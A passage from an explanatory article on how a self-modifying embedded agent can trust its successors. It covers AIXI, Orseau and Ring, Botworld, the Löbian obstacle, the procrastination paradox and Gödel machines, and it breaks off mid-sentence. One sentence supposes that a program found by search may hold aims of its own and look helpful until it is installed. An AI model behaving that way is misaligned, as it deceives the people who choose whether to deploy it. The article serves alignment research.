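# Naturalistic self-modification: how an agent that is part of its world can trust what it turns itself into

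## Agents that are physical parts of their world

Naturalistic self-modification is the problem of how an agent that is a physical object should decide whether to change its own workings. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, so things in that environment can read, change or destroy it. People and robots are embedded agents, unlike the idealised agents in most textbooks. The subject belongs to mathematical logic and decision theory (the study of how to choose well), and much of the work on it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Nobody has yet fully described an agent that can repeatedly approve new versions of itself on the same grounds it uses to judge its other actions.

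Suppose a robot in a workshop full of loose parts has to move a heavy crate. It can build a lever, build a second robot to do the pushing, or build a faster processor and install it in its own body to come up with a better plan. Physically, these are all the same kind of act, since in each case an arm puts pieces of matter together. But some of the results are much harder to predict than others. The robot can work out what a lever will do, but what the second robot will do depends on that robot's decisions, and what the first robot will do with a faster processor depends on thoughts it cannot have yet. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has something as versatile as arms and fingers can in principle access its own source code.

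### The wall around the standard agent

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideally rational agent, leaves the workshop case out from the start. AIXI sits behind a Cartesian boundary: an assumed wall between agent and environment, crossed only by observations coming in (with rewards attached) and actions going out. The name recalls Descartes, who held mind and body to be separate substances. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong without the wall, write AIXI's choice of action at step k like this:

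$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In the formula, q stands for a program that might be running the world, and U for a universal computer. The last sum, at the right-hand end, covers every program that would produce the observations o and rewards r given the agent's actions a. A program of length ℓ(q) gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so simpler worlds count for more. The rest of the formula adds up the rewards from now until a final step m, averages over what the world may send back, and picks the best action at each step.

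The row of max signs in AIXI's formula assumes a wall between the agent and its environment. Each max after the first stands for a later moment at which the agent, still running and unaltered, again picks the best action. AIXI therefore plans today on the assumption that it will also maximise tomorrow. Behind the wall this assumption is harmless, because nothing can alter the agent. For the workshop robot it may be false, because a falling crate, a technician or the robot's own arm may have altered the machine that is supposed to do tomorrow's maximising. An agent of AIXI's type could perhaps learn that its actions stop having any effect after certain events, but it cannot represent the reason, which is that something changed the code that chooses its actions.

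AIXI is also uncomputable, so no physical machine could run its formula, even though a computer could run every world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because the agent and its world are made of different stuff.

### Letting the environment run the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, makes the agent part of its environment in two stages. It starts with an agent that can already rewrite itself. At each time step the agent's policy, the program that determines what it does, outputs an action and the policy to use at the next step. The first stage puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. The agent now only proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy it will actually have, which may differ because a technician has patched it or a fault has damaged it. In the second stage the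 environment also does the computing, so no outside machine remains. The theory then no longer needs a rule about how long the agent may think, because the physics of the environment determines that.

Actions and observations as separate items then drop out, and what is left is a region of the world whose contents change over time. The best agent is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \big( \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \big)$$

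where the symbols do the following work:

- $\pi_t$ is the policy at time t, meaning all the bits, code and memory together, in the agent's region of the world. $\pi_{1:t}$ is the history of those bits up to time t, and $\pi_{<t}$ the history up to the step before.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ the set of those at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long. The limit applies only to the starting program. Without it the best starting program might be infinitely long.
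- $\rho$ is the environment. Given everything so far, it fixes how probable each possible next state of the agent is. It can stand for the true laws of the world or for somebody's best estimate of them.
- $u$ is the utility function, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the discount factor, the weight that a score at time t carries. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total finite.
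- $V$ is the value: the expected sum of all discounted scores still to come.

AIXI's formula has a max at every step. Orseau and Ring's formula has only one, at the front, over the starting program, followed only by probabilities. They conclude that genuine choice belongs only to whoever writes $\pi_1$, such as a team of programmers, who are also part of the environment.

Their illustration uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells. A pattern inside the patch is its "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can fly in and destroy it. The best starting patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, which may require the agent to detect and dodge gliders or move elsewhere. It soon becomes impossible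 to tell where the agent ends and the rest of the grid begins.

The paper shows that an agent in this setting can in principle predict that people will upgrade its code, which AIXI cannot do. It also shows that no agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any given agent, one can construct an environment that never rewards that agent and always gives every other agent the full reward, because reward can depend as much on what an agent is as on what it does.

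The model's weakness here is that it ranks agents from the outside. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they sidestep self-reference. They select the candidate program with the highest computed value and leave that program to handle questions about itself if doing so is useful. This is a reasonable way to define a target, but it tells a designer very little about how an agent inside the world should reason about what it is about to become. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) accept the framework as a better fit for the real world and then show that such reasoning leads to problems.

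### Trusting what one cannot predict

A successor is any agent that an agent builds or turns into, including its own unchanged self at the next moment. Demski, in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), calls the earlier agent the predecessor and adds that researchers usually picture the two as one agent at different times. A design tiles if its agents approve successors of the same design, indefinitely. The image of a floor covered in identical tiles goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In *Tiling agents theory*, he defines the field as the study of self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves. He made clear in his 2013 announcement of the first tiling paper that the similarity has to include the goals.

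A good property seldom tiles (persists from an agent to its successors) on its own. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that one normally has to examine a whole architecture, because the argument that one property will last depends on other properties lasting too. For example, an honest agent that vets its successors carelessly will not have honest descendants for long.

An agent usually cannot compute everything its successor will do, which makes the successor harder to approve but not necessarily impossible. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Vingean reflection*, a page on the explanatory wiki Arbital, with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would answer them, and they would have had little need for the machine if they had. But they knew how it searched the tree of possible games,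 and from that they could reasonably conclude that it would try to win and be effective at it.

The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting the successor's exact actions. In formal work, the agent may reason about *every* action the successor might take and show that each would be acceptable, but it may not rely on the successor taking one particular action that it has worked out in advance. In Yudkowsky's terms, the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers.

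The requirement applies even to an agent that builds nothing. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute does not know what those thoughts will be, but the extra minute is worthwhile only if the player expects to use it trying to win. An agent is reflectively stable if, when it examines how it thinks, it wants to keep thinking that way. An agent without this property will change how it thinks if it has the tools to do so.

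### No special rule for building agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* sets out a further requirement, called the naturalistic principle. Under this principle, an agent should judge building or changing an agent by its consequences, as it would any other action. This rules out special rules for self-modification, such as an extra axiom about successors or a clause saying that copies of oneself are always fine. The workshop robot should decide whether to build a second robot on the same kind of grounds it would use to decide whether to build a lever.

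A designer might want a special rule because the ordinary standard for trusting a successor looks too strict. In the straightforward design, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot trust a successor that uses the same formal theory (the Löbian obstacle). The designer could remove this difficulty with one line of code that approves any successor identical to the agent running it.

But such a line needs a definition of "successor", and nothing in the workshop provides one. Thermostats, winches with automatic cut-offs and machines that play chess all fall between the lever and the second robot. The agent will treat things near the line wrongly, and if it badly wants some result, it has a reason to build whatever falls on the convenient side. Second, an agent that accepts its copies because a rule says to has learned nothing about whether they will do well, so it passes on any flaw in the design.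 A ban on self-modification, which a cautious engineer might prefer, avoids the second problem but not the first, since the agent can still build a machine that does its thinking for it.

The forum post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* combines all three demands in one small puzzle. In every round, an agent has to answer a hard mathematical question and design the agent that will face the next round. It has far too little time to answer all the questions at the start, so it cannot know what its successors will answer, and the Vingean principle applies. The puzzle involves tiling because the solution has to reproduce itself from round to round. It is naturalistic because one method has to both answer the question and design the successor.

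### Botworld

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong in the abstract, and in early 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both recent recruits to MIRI, built a toy world to test them. MIRI (2014) published the technical report, *Botworld 1.0*, on April 10. Botworld is a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, but with much more in each cell. A cell is either a wall or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. At each step, every square updates based on its contents and those of the neighboring squares.

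*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014), a bare version of the Botworld source code, gives each robot a frame, a processor, a stock of carried items and a memory. The memory is a row of registers, including one for the program, one for the robot's input and one for the command it will issue next. The processor's speed determines how many instructions the robot can carry out per step. There are seven commands: move, lift, drop, inspect, destroy, build and pass.

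- Inspecting a robot reveals its processor and the full contents of its memory.
- Destroying a robot breaks it into a frame, a processor and blank registers, which fall to the ground along with whatever it was carrying. Shields block inspections and attacks unless the attempts outnumber them.
- Building takes exactly one frame, exactly one processor and any number of registers that lie in the square. The builder writes the new robot's memory.

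Robots have no command for overwriting another robot's program in place, so to turn an enemy into an ally, a robot has to destroy it and rebuild it from the parts. A robot also can't replace its own processor. If it finds a faster one, it can upgrade only by building a second robot around that processor and giving its own program to the new robot.

Robots in Botworld, on the other hand, constantly change their own programs. A robot's register machine deletes instructions from the program register as it executes them. To keep acting, the robot must eventually copy in either the old program or a different one, so even keeping the same program requires self-modification.

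In the discussion that followed the release, Soares described a short game played on two squares, side by side. The left square is the player's home, and the score is the total value of what the robots there hold at the end. The player's robot starts at home with nothing, and the robot on the right holds something valuable. Once a visitor has stood next to the right-hand robot for a couple of turns, that robot inspects the visitor's program. If the program is the smallest one that never does anything, the right-hand robot moves left with what it holds. Otherwise it stays put.

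Suppose the player's robot runs a general-purpose planner, which searches for the program that would earn the most and issues the commands that program would issue. It finds that the best program moves right and then becomes a machine that does nothing, so it moves right and issues no more commands. These are exactly the commands the best program would issue, but the planner is still in the robot's memory, where the other robot finds it, so the score is zero. A robot with the command to move right in its output register and an empty program register wins the game.

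This could not happen behind a Cartesian boundary. There, as Soares and Fallenstein explain in the report, an agent that can prove that some program would earn a given amount can earn at least that amount by copying the program's outputs. The guarantee fails once someone can inspect the agent's program. The game is a small version of the environment in which Orseau and Ring's agent earns nothing. One reader objected that AIXI is a learner and shouldn't be judged on a single short game, and Soares replied that he was assuming it had already trained on the game. Either way, the planner's mistake was to choose only among commands and treat its own program as fixed. A planner that also considered writing to its own registers, and judged that option by the same standard, could have won.

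Another reader objected that self-modification is useful to agents that can analyse programs, prove theorems or plan far ahead, and that no such agent would run on Botworld's register machines, whose language has four instructions. Soares and Fallenstein address this in the technical report, where they write that they may use an easier language when they model particular decision problems, since many robot programs will have to reason about Botworld's own laws. Soares had already told a different commenter that Botworld was meant to help people understand progress on the open problems, not to solve them directly. In his follow-up post, *Exploring Botworld*, he described the intended use as complex agents playing simple games, with the reader following along, and said there were no plans to make it more than an explanatory tool. The objection therefore mostly stands, because Botworld gives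 worked examples but no experimental evidence about agents that reason by proof. Botworld also keeps a boundary between agent and environment, since robot parts are basic objects in it, whereas real processors consist of atoms like everything else. Other robots can break that boundary, as Soares and Fallenstein intended.

### Where self-modification sits among the problems of embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant grouped these difficulties under one name in *Embedded Agency*, published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei sees the game on a screen, acts on it with a controller and can model all of it in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of its parts.

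Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's problems into four groups. Decision theory, in their sense, covers what it means for an agent to choose when its choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models covers how an agent can model a world too large for it to represent in full. Robust delegation covers how an agent can make a successor, often a smarter one, that will stay true to the agent's goals. Subsystem alignment covers how an agent can keep its own parts from working against the whole.

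Self-modification falls under robust delegation because an agent that rewrites itself is handing over to a successor. Each has all the power in a sense, the original agent because it decides exactly what comes next, and the successor because it is more intelligent and will be the one to act. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that merely learns over time, or one that builds a powerful tool, in the same way. This is another form of the naturalistic principle, since the question of what an agent can safely hand over to applies equally to a lever, a robot and a processor.

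They also warn that the groups overlap, and self-modification depends heavily on two of the others. It needs decision theory because an agent considering a rewrite has to compare accepting it with staying as it is. This comparison can fail if the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will decline. The usual way to calculate the probability of a good outcome (B) if the agent accepts (A) is to divide P(A and B) by P(A). Here both are zero, so the result is undefined and the agent can't use it to weigh its options.

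An agent that is part of its world needs embedded world-models because, according to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the agent itself. So the Vingean principle applies not only to smarter agents but also to the agent's own unchanged self one minute from now, which is too large for it to simulate in full. The agent has to be uncertain about outputs that strictly follow from code it possesses, which is an example of logical uncertainty.

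The link to subsystem alignment is looser and depends on how the agent finds its improvements. If an agent searches a space of programs that includes other agents, it may find one with aims of its own, which would have an incentive to look helpful until it is installed. This risk is lower for a workshop robot that writes its new software line by line than for one that tests millions of candidates and installs whichever scores best.

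## Proving that a rewritten self is safe

An agent that searches for improvements to itself does not have to trust the search if it checks each result before installing it. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 model does this, using formal proof as the check. They wanted the agent to approve a new version of itself by the same argument that had persuaded its designers to build the original agent. They found that the argument fails if the new version uses the same mathematics.

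### One observation and one action

The model covers a single decision, in which the agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and takes one action a from a finite set A. A policy assigns an action to every observation. The action determines both what the agent's body does and what the agent's next internal state will be. An agent that leaves its code unchanged has therefore also chosen its next internal state, and the model treats that choice exactly like a rewrite.

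Nearly everything the agent knows about the world is in one function, EU. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate its values. It may be able to prove from the definition that one action is at least as good as another without knowing the expected utility of either.

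The agent is a suggester-verifier: an untrusted part, the suggester, proposes an action with a proof, and a trusted part, the verifier, checks the proof. It also has a fallback policy, written π_fb, which gives a default action such as doing nothing. After observing o, the suggester has to supply an action a and a formal proof of the target theorem

$$EU(o,a) \;\geq\; EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)),$$

which states that a is at least as good as the default. The proof must be in a fixed theory T, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof has a mistake in it, or the suggester comes up with nothing, the agent takes the default action.

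This agent always takes either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. Its designers therefore argue that if everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback policy, however the suggester works.

### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose action a installs a successor that will observe o′ at the next step and follow a policy π′. The successor is also a suggester-verifier, with its own theory T′, suggester and fallback policy π′_fb. To install it, the present agent needs a proof in T of the target theorem for a. Fallenstein and Soares derive one from three assumptions, in which "T ⊢" means "T proves that".

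1. The action does install the successor, and the value of the action depends on what the successor then does:
$$T \vdash EU(o,a) = P'(*)\cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o' \in O} P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$
Here P′(o′) is the probability that the successor observes o′, and EU′ is expected utility from the successor's position. The star stands for a breakdown of the Cartesian boundary, after which "observe, then act" no longer describes what happens. EU′_* is the expected utility in that case.

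2. The new fallback policy is good enough. Even if the successor only ever took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's default:
$$T \vdash P'(*)\cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o' \in O} P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o')) \;\geq\; EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

3. If the successor's theory proves something, it is true. With □φ for "φ is provable" and a subscript for the theory, this reads, for every formula φ:
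$$T \vdash \forall n:\; \Box_{T'}\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)$$

By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that for each o′ there are only two possibilities. Either π′ takes the default action, or T′ proves that its action is at least as good as the default:

$$T \vdash \forall o':\; \pi'(o')=\pi'_{fb}(o') \;\lor\; \Box_{T'}\big(EU'(o',\pi'(o')) \geq EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o'))\big)$$

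If the successor takes its default action, the two values are equal, so the inequality holds. Otherwise, the agent has only established that T′ *proves* the inequality. The third assumption lets the agent infer from this that the inequality is true, and this is the only step in the proof that uses that assumption. The successor's actual choice is therefore at least as good as its default for every o′. The first two assumptions then let the agent weight these inequalities by the probabilities and add them up to get the target theorem.

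The agent never works out what the successor will do, so the proof satisfies the Vingean principle. The proof also repeats the designers' own argument almost word for word.

### Why the box will not come off

The natural choice is for the successor to keep the theory its predecessor used, so that T′ = T. The third assumption then requires T to prove, for every φ, that φ is true if T proves it. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out for any consistent theory containing basic arithmetic:

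$$\text{if } \; T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \; \text{ then } \; T \vdash \varphi.$$

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. It follows that adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Since "not φ" contradicts T, T proves φ.

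A theory that satisfied the third assumption for itself would therefore prove every φ, including 0 = 1. It would also prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as its default, which would make the new fallback policy the worst policy there is. Mathematicians generally take ZFC to be consistent, and if it is, it does not satisfy the assumption for itself. The agent can then prove that the successor's action is provably at least as good as the default, but it can't conclude that the action is at least as good. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even if the successor is identical to the agent except for a faster suggester.

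### The button that nobody presses

Adding the missing assumption as an axiom can go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can take action 1, which presses the button and has value 1, or action 0, which does nothing. After action 0, the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so the value of action 0 is the value of whatever the agent does then. The agent presses the button by default and waits only if it has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1.

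The extra axiom makes it easy for the agent to prove that waiting now is worth 1. At the next step it will either press the button, which is worth 1, or wait. It will wait only if it has proved that waiting is worth 1, and under the axiom anything it has proved is true. Waiting now is therefore worth 1 in both cases, so the agent waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button, a result called the procrastination paradox.

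The informal reasoning that leads to the bad decision only needs an agent with enough trust in its successor's reasoning. It does not depend on formal proof, so one cannot dismiss the problem just because a theory with this axiom is inconsistent and proves everything. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system that used probabilities in place of proofs ran into almost the same paradox.

An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button. The argument for waiting fails because ZFC can't remove the box, so the verifier receives no valid proof and the agent takes its default action. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. The agent's lack of trust is a problem when a rewrite is good, but here it leads the agent to press the button, so a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

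### Two ways to keep some of the trust

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. These theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach from smaller sizes. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. It cannot avoid this limit by leaving its code alone, because the unchanged agent would still use T₇, and T₇ does not prove that whatever T₇ proves is true.

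An adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was evaluating MIRI's work, proposed starting at a much higher number as an easy fix. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that finite approaches help in a sense but do not address the underlying problem. He wrote that MIRI had no plan to run such agents and was studying the symptom to find out why its best models of reasoning cannot handle self-reference. This more or less concedes that a higher number would be enough in practice. The theoretical objection remains, because the agent still loses some mathematical strength with each rewrite, however good the rewrite is.

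The second repair never runs out. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, defines theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on by

$$S_n := PA + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow Con(S_{n+1})\big),$$

where PA is Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), Con(S) means "S is consistent", and ψ(n) means "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". For any particular n, a mechanical check confirms ψ(n), so Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot confirm ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Each theory therefore covers its immediate successor, and no theory covers itself.

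Fallenstein shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. The proof starts by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent, so some smallest number n encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Sₙ is then no stronger than PA, Sₙ₋₁ is PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to S₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, so it proves that S₀ is consistent if ZFC is inconsistent. Equivalently, it proves that ZFC is consistent if S₀ is inconsistent. If S₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The theories are also sound, meaning they prove only true statements.

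The guarantee covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case, so the agent may trust only those. If Sₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this kind, a finite calculation would confirm a counterexample, and Sₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. In a computable world, "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ" has this form. The guarantee does not cover "somebody presses the button at some time", because no finite check could refute it. The procrastination paradox depends on statements of this second kind.

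Expected utility has to be put into the permitted form too. Fallenstein and Soares do it by giving each future time step t its own utility, with a discount factor γ_t as in Orseau and Ring's model. The suggester must then prove that for all numbers m and n

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\, EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\, EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t).$$

The left side gives action a the highest possible score at every step after m, and the right side gives the default nothing after step n. If the default is better, a finite calculation will show this for some m and n, as long as the quantities are computable fractions. A goal that is indifferent to timing, like the button agent's, does not fit this format.

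The theories in the sequence still get weaker, since Sₙ proves the consistency of Sₙ₊₁, and Sₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein showed that their proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, stops decreasing after finitely many steps. According to the forum post *Vingean reflection open problems*, a construction called the consistency waterfall avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, though nobody regards it as a definitive solution.

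Some restriction on trust is unavoidable if the theories are to be sound. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that in an endless sequence of theories, each can prove that the next is consistent, and even that it is 1-consistent, which excludes false theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that...". 2-consistency also excludes false theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z...". No computer can list an endless sequence of reasonably strong theories that are all 2-consistent and each prove that the next is 2-consistent. An agent has to be able to write down its successor's theory, so it would have little use for a sequence that no computer can list.

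### Gödel machines

The 2014 agent looks very similar to a well-known earlier design, the Gödel machine. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, as soon as it proves that the rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. He argues that any such rewrite is the best available, because leaving the code as it is includes the option of continuing to search for something better. In the terms of the 2014 model, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier whose fallback policy is to remain a suggester-verifier.

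The 2014 model's proof does not carry over to the Gödel machine. If the machine considers turning into another Gödel machine with the same theory, it meets the Löbian obstacle. It also has a problem with any rewrite, because it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, which requires an upper limit on how well staying the same could turn out. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that its unchanged self will one day derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the unchanged machine might then approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. An agent whose default is to do nothing avoids this problem, because the value of doing nothing does not depend on whether its theory is consistent.

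Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's theorem limits his machine, which must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. He does not think this should worry anyone, since humans could not do much without a proof either. This reply is fair for obscure mathematical truths but weaker for the Löbian obstacle. In that case, the designers have a reason to approve the successor, because they believe that the theorems of T are true. The machine cannot use this belief, although the designers relied on it when they built the machine.

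### Trust inside a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of this theory in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguish outer HOL, the logic the program uses, from inner HOL, a description of the same logic written inside it. Kumar and others had already shown that whatever is provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it. The new code builds a model in which each inner statement means the same as its outer counterpart. So if a statement is provable in inner HOL, its counterpart holds in outer HOL. This requires assuming in outer HOL that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The inner proofs cannot use that assumption, so the principle can be applied only once.

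Fallenstein and Kumar show why one use of the principle may not be enough with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If an update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, one use is enough. If an update may also change the mechanism, the system needs to apply the principle repeatedly. Their solution is model polymorphism. The system installs an update only with a proof that, for every number t, the new version and its descendants stay safe for t updates, assuming there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Approving the update requires one more cardinal but also uses up one update, so the two changes cancel. Unlike the agent that starts with T₇, the system therefore has no fixed limit on its number of updates. The construction requires a stronger assumption, which holds if there is a Mahlo cardinal,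 a much larger infinity that set theorists use.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties were. Fallenstein and a collaborator did find difficulties that the theory had not revealed, mostly because statements in HOL can contain variables that stand for types. They next aimed to build toy agents that reason with model polymorphism.

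An outside reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project complained that the paper used self-updating programs as its motivation but did not try one, and warned that the approach might fail at scale in hard-to-predict ways. The reviewer also noted that the system seemed to lack a working proof checker *inside* HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Soares agreed and reported that the follow-up was going slowly because HOL itself needed development. Kumar's team had tried to build such an agent in Botworld by the time he was interviewed for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). They had much of the infrastructure and a better idea of what the proof would take, but no finished agent.

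Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, has since built a related self-modifying program. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes it as a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change the rules of the one below. An untrusted proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search procedure, submits a change with a proof, and the small trusted core of the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. One change gave a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluated to 24. The system accepted it because everything that had worked before still worked, but rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. This design is very close to a suggester-verifier, and it answers part of the reviewer's complaint. But the program has no goals in the world, and it cannot modify the Lean core,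 so it never has to approve a new proof checker. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

### What is left of the boundary

The 2014 agent has to prove that its successor will do well, whereas AIXI assumes that it will still be maximising in the future. In other ways the 2014 agent is still separated from its environment. Its observations and actions come from fixed lists, and nothing interferes with the verifier while it checks a proof in the large time step between an observation and an action. Fallenstein and Soares grant that the Gödel machine is somewhat more realistic here, because it does not use such large time steps.

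The star covers anything that does not fit. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) applies the same proof to a diagram of causes and effects in which the successor is one node. P′(*) is then the probability that this node does not run the program the agent tried to install, perhaps because of a cosmic ray, a hardware fault or another agent.

The calculation needs only one probability and one average value for breakdowns. Suppose the present default is worth 0.5 and the successor's default is worth 0.6 if all goes well. With a 2 per cent chance of a breakdown, the agent can assume that breakdowns are worth nothing and still guarantee an expected value of 0.588, which is above 0.5, so it can approve the rewrite. With a 30 per cent chance, the guarantee drops to 0.42, and the agent needs to know what a breakdown would be like. The model doesn't provide this information, because it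 averages together cases as different as a falling crate crushing the robot, a technician improving it and a rival taking it over.

Fallenstein and Soares began their paper by suggesting that a self-improving system might one day spread itself over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. In their model, such a successor makes no single observation and takes no single action, so it too would have to be classed under the star.

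## Trusting copies, notes and theorem provers found in the world

An agent spread over many computers gets most of its results from outside the part that is currently reasoning. The workshop robot also relies on such results when it rereads an old note or has a second robot check a calculation. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes an AI that does its mathematics in Peano arithmetic (PA) and comes across an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a statement only after finding a formal proof of it. The prover then displays a lemma that the AI could use. The AI can prove that the lemma is provable in PA, but because of Löb's theorem it can't infer the lemma from this. If its own reasoning module had found the same proof, the AI would have used the lemma straight away.

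### Four kinds of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents calls for four kinds of trust. All four seem reasonable, but Löb's theorem makes each of them difficult.

- Indefinitely tiling trust: an agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on forever, without the trust running out.
- Reflectively coherent quantified belief: an agent that believes it can prove A(n) for every number n also believes that A(n) is true for every n.
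- Reflective trust: an agent that knows it could prove a statement can rely on the statement without carrying out the proof.
- Naturalistic trust: an agent gives the output of a system in the world the same weight as that of an identical part of itself.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) shows that a machine without reflective trust may have to run an infeasible computation even though it has already proved what the result will be. For example, it might have a short proof that a certain algorithm will produce a proof of A, while the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

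Yudkowsky and Herreshoff achieved indefinitely tiling trust and reflectively coherent quantified belief by technical means, but not reflective or naturalistic trust. Their success with quantified belief can only be partial. A theory S has this property for a formula A if, whenever S proves that every A(g) is provable in S, it also proves that A(g) is true for all g. Weaver proved that no consistent theory that contains PA, and whose axioms a computer can list, has the property for every A. Let A(g) be "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every A(g) is provable, because either g encodes no such proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then conclude that A(g) is true for all g, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

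### The waterfall

One attempt to get trust that never runs out uses an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each Tₙ has axioms stating that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, but this makes T₀ inconsistent even though no theory has an axiom about its own soundness. The theories are all built alike, so T₀ can show that adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves that anything provable in T₀ is also provable in T₁, and hence true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this about itself is inconsistent.

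Herreshoff's construction, the waterfall, prevents this by putting a condition in front of the axioms. For every formula φ, Tₙ contains

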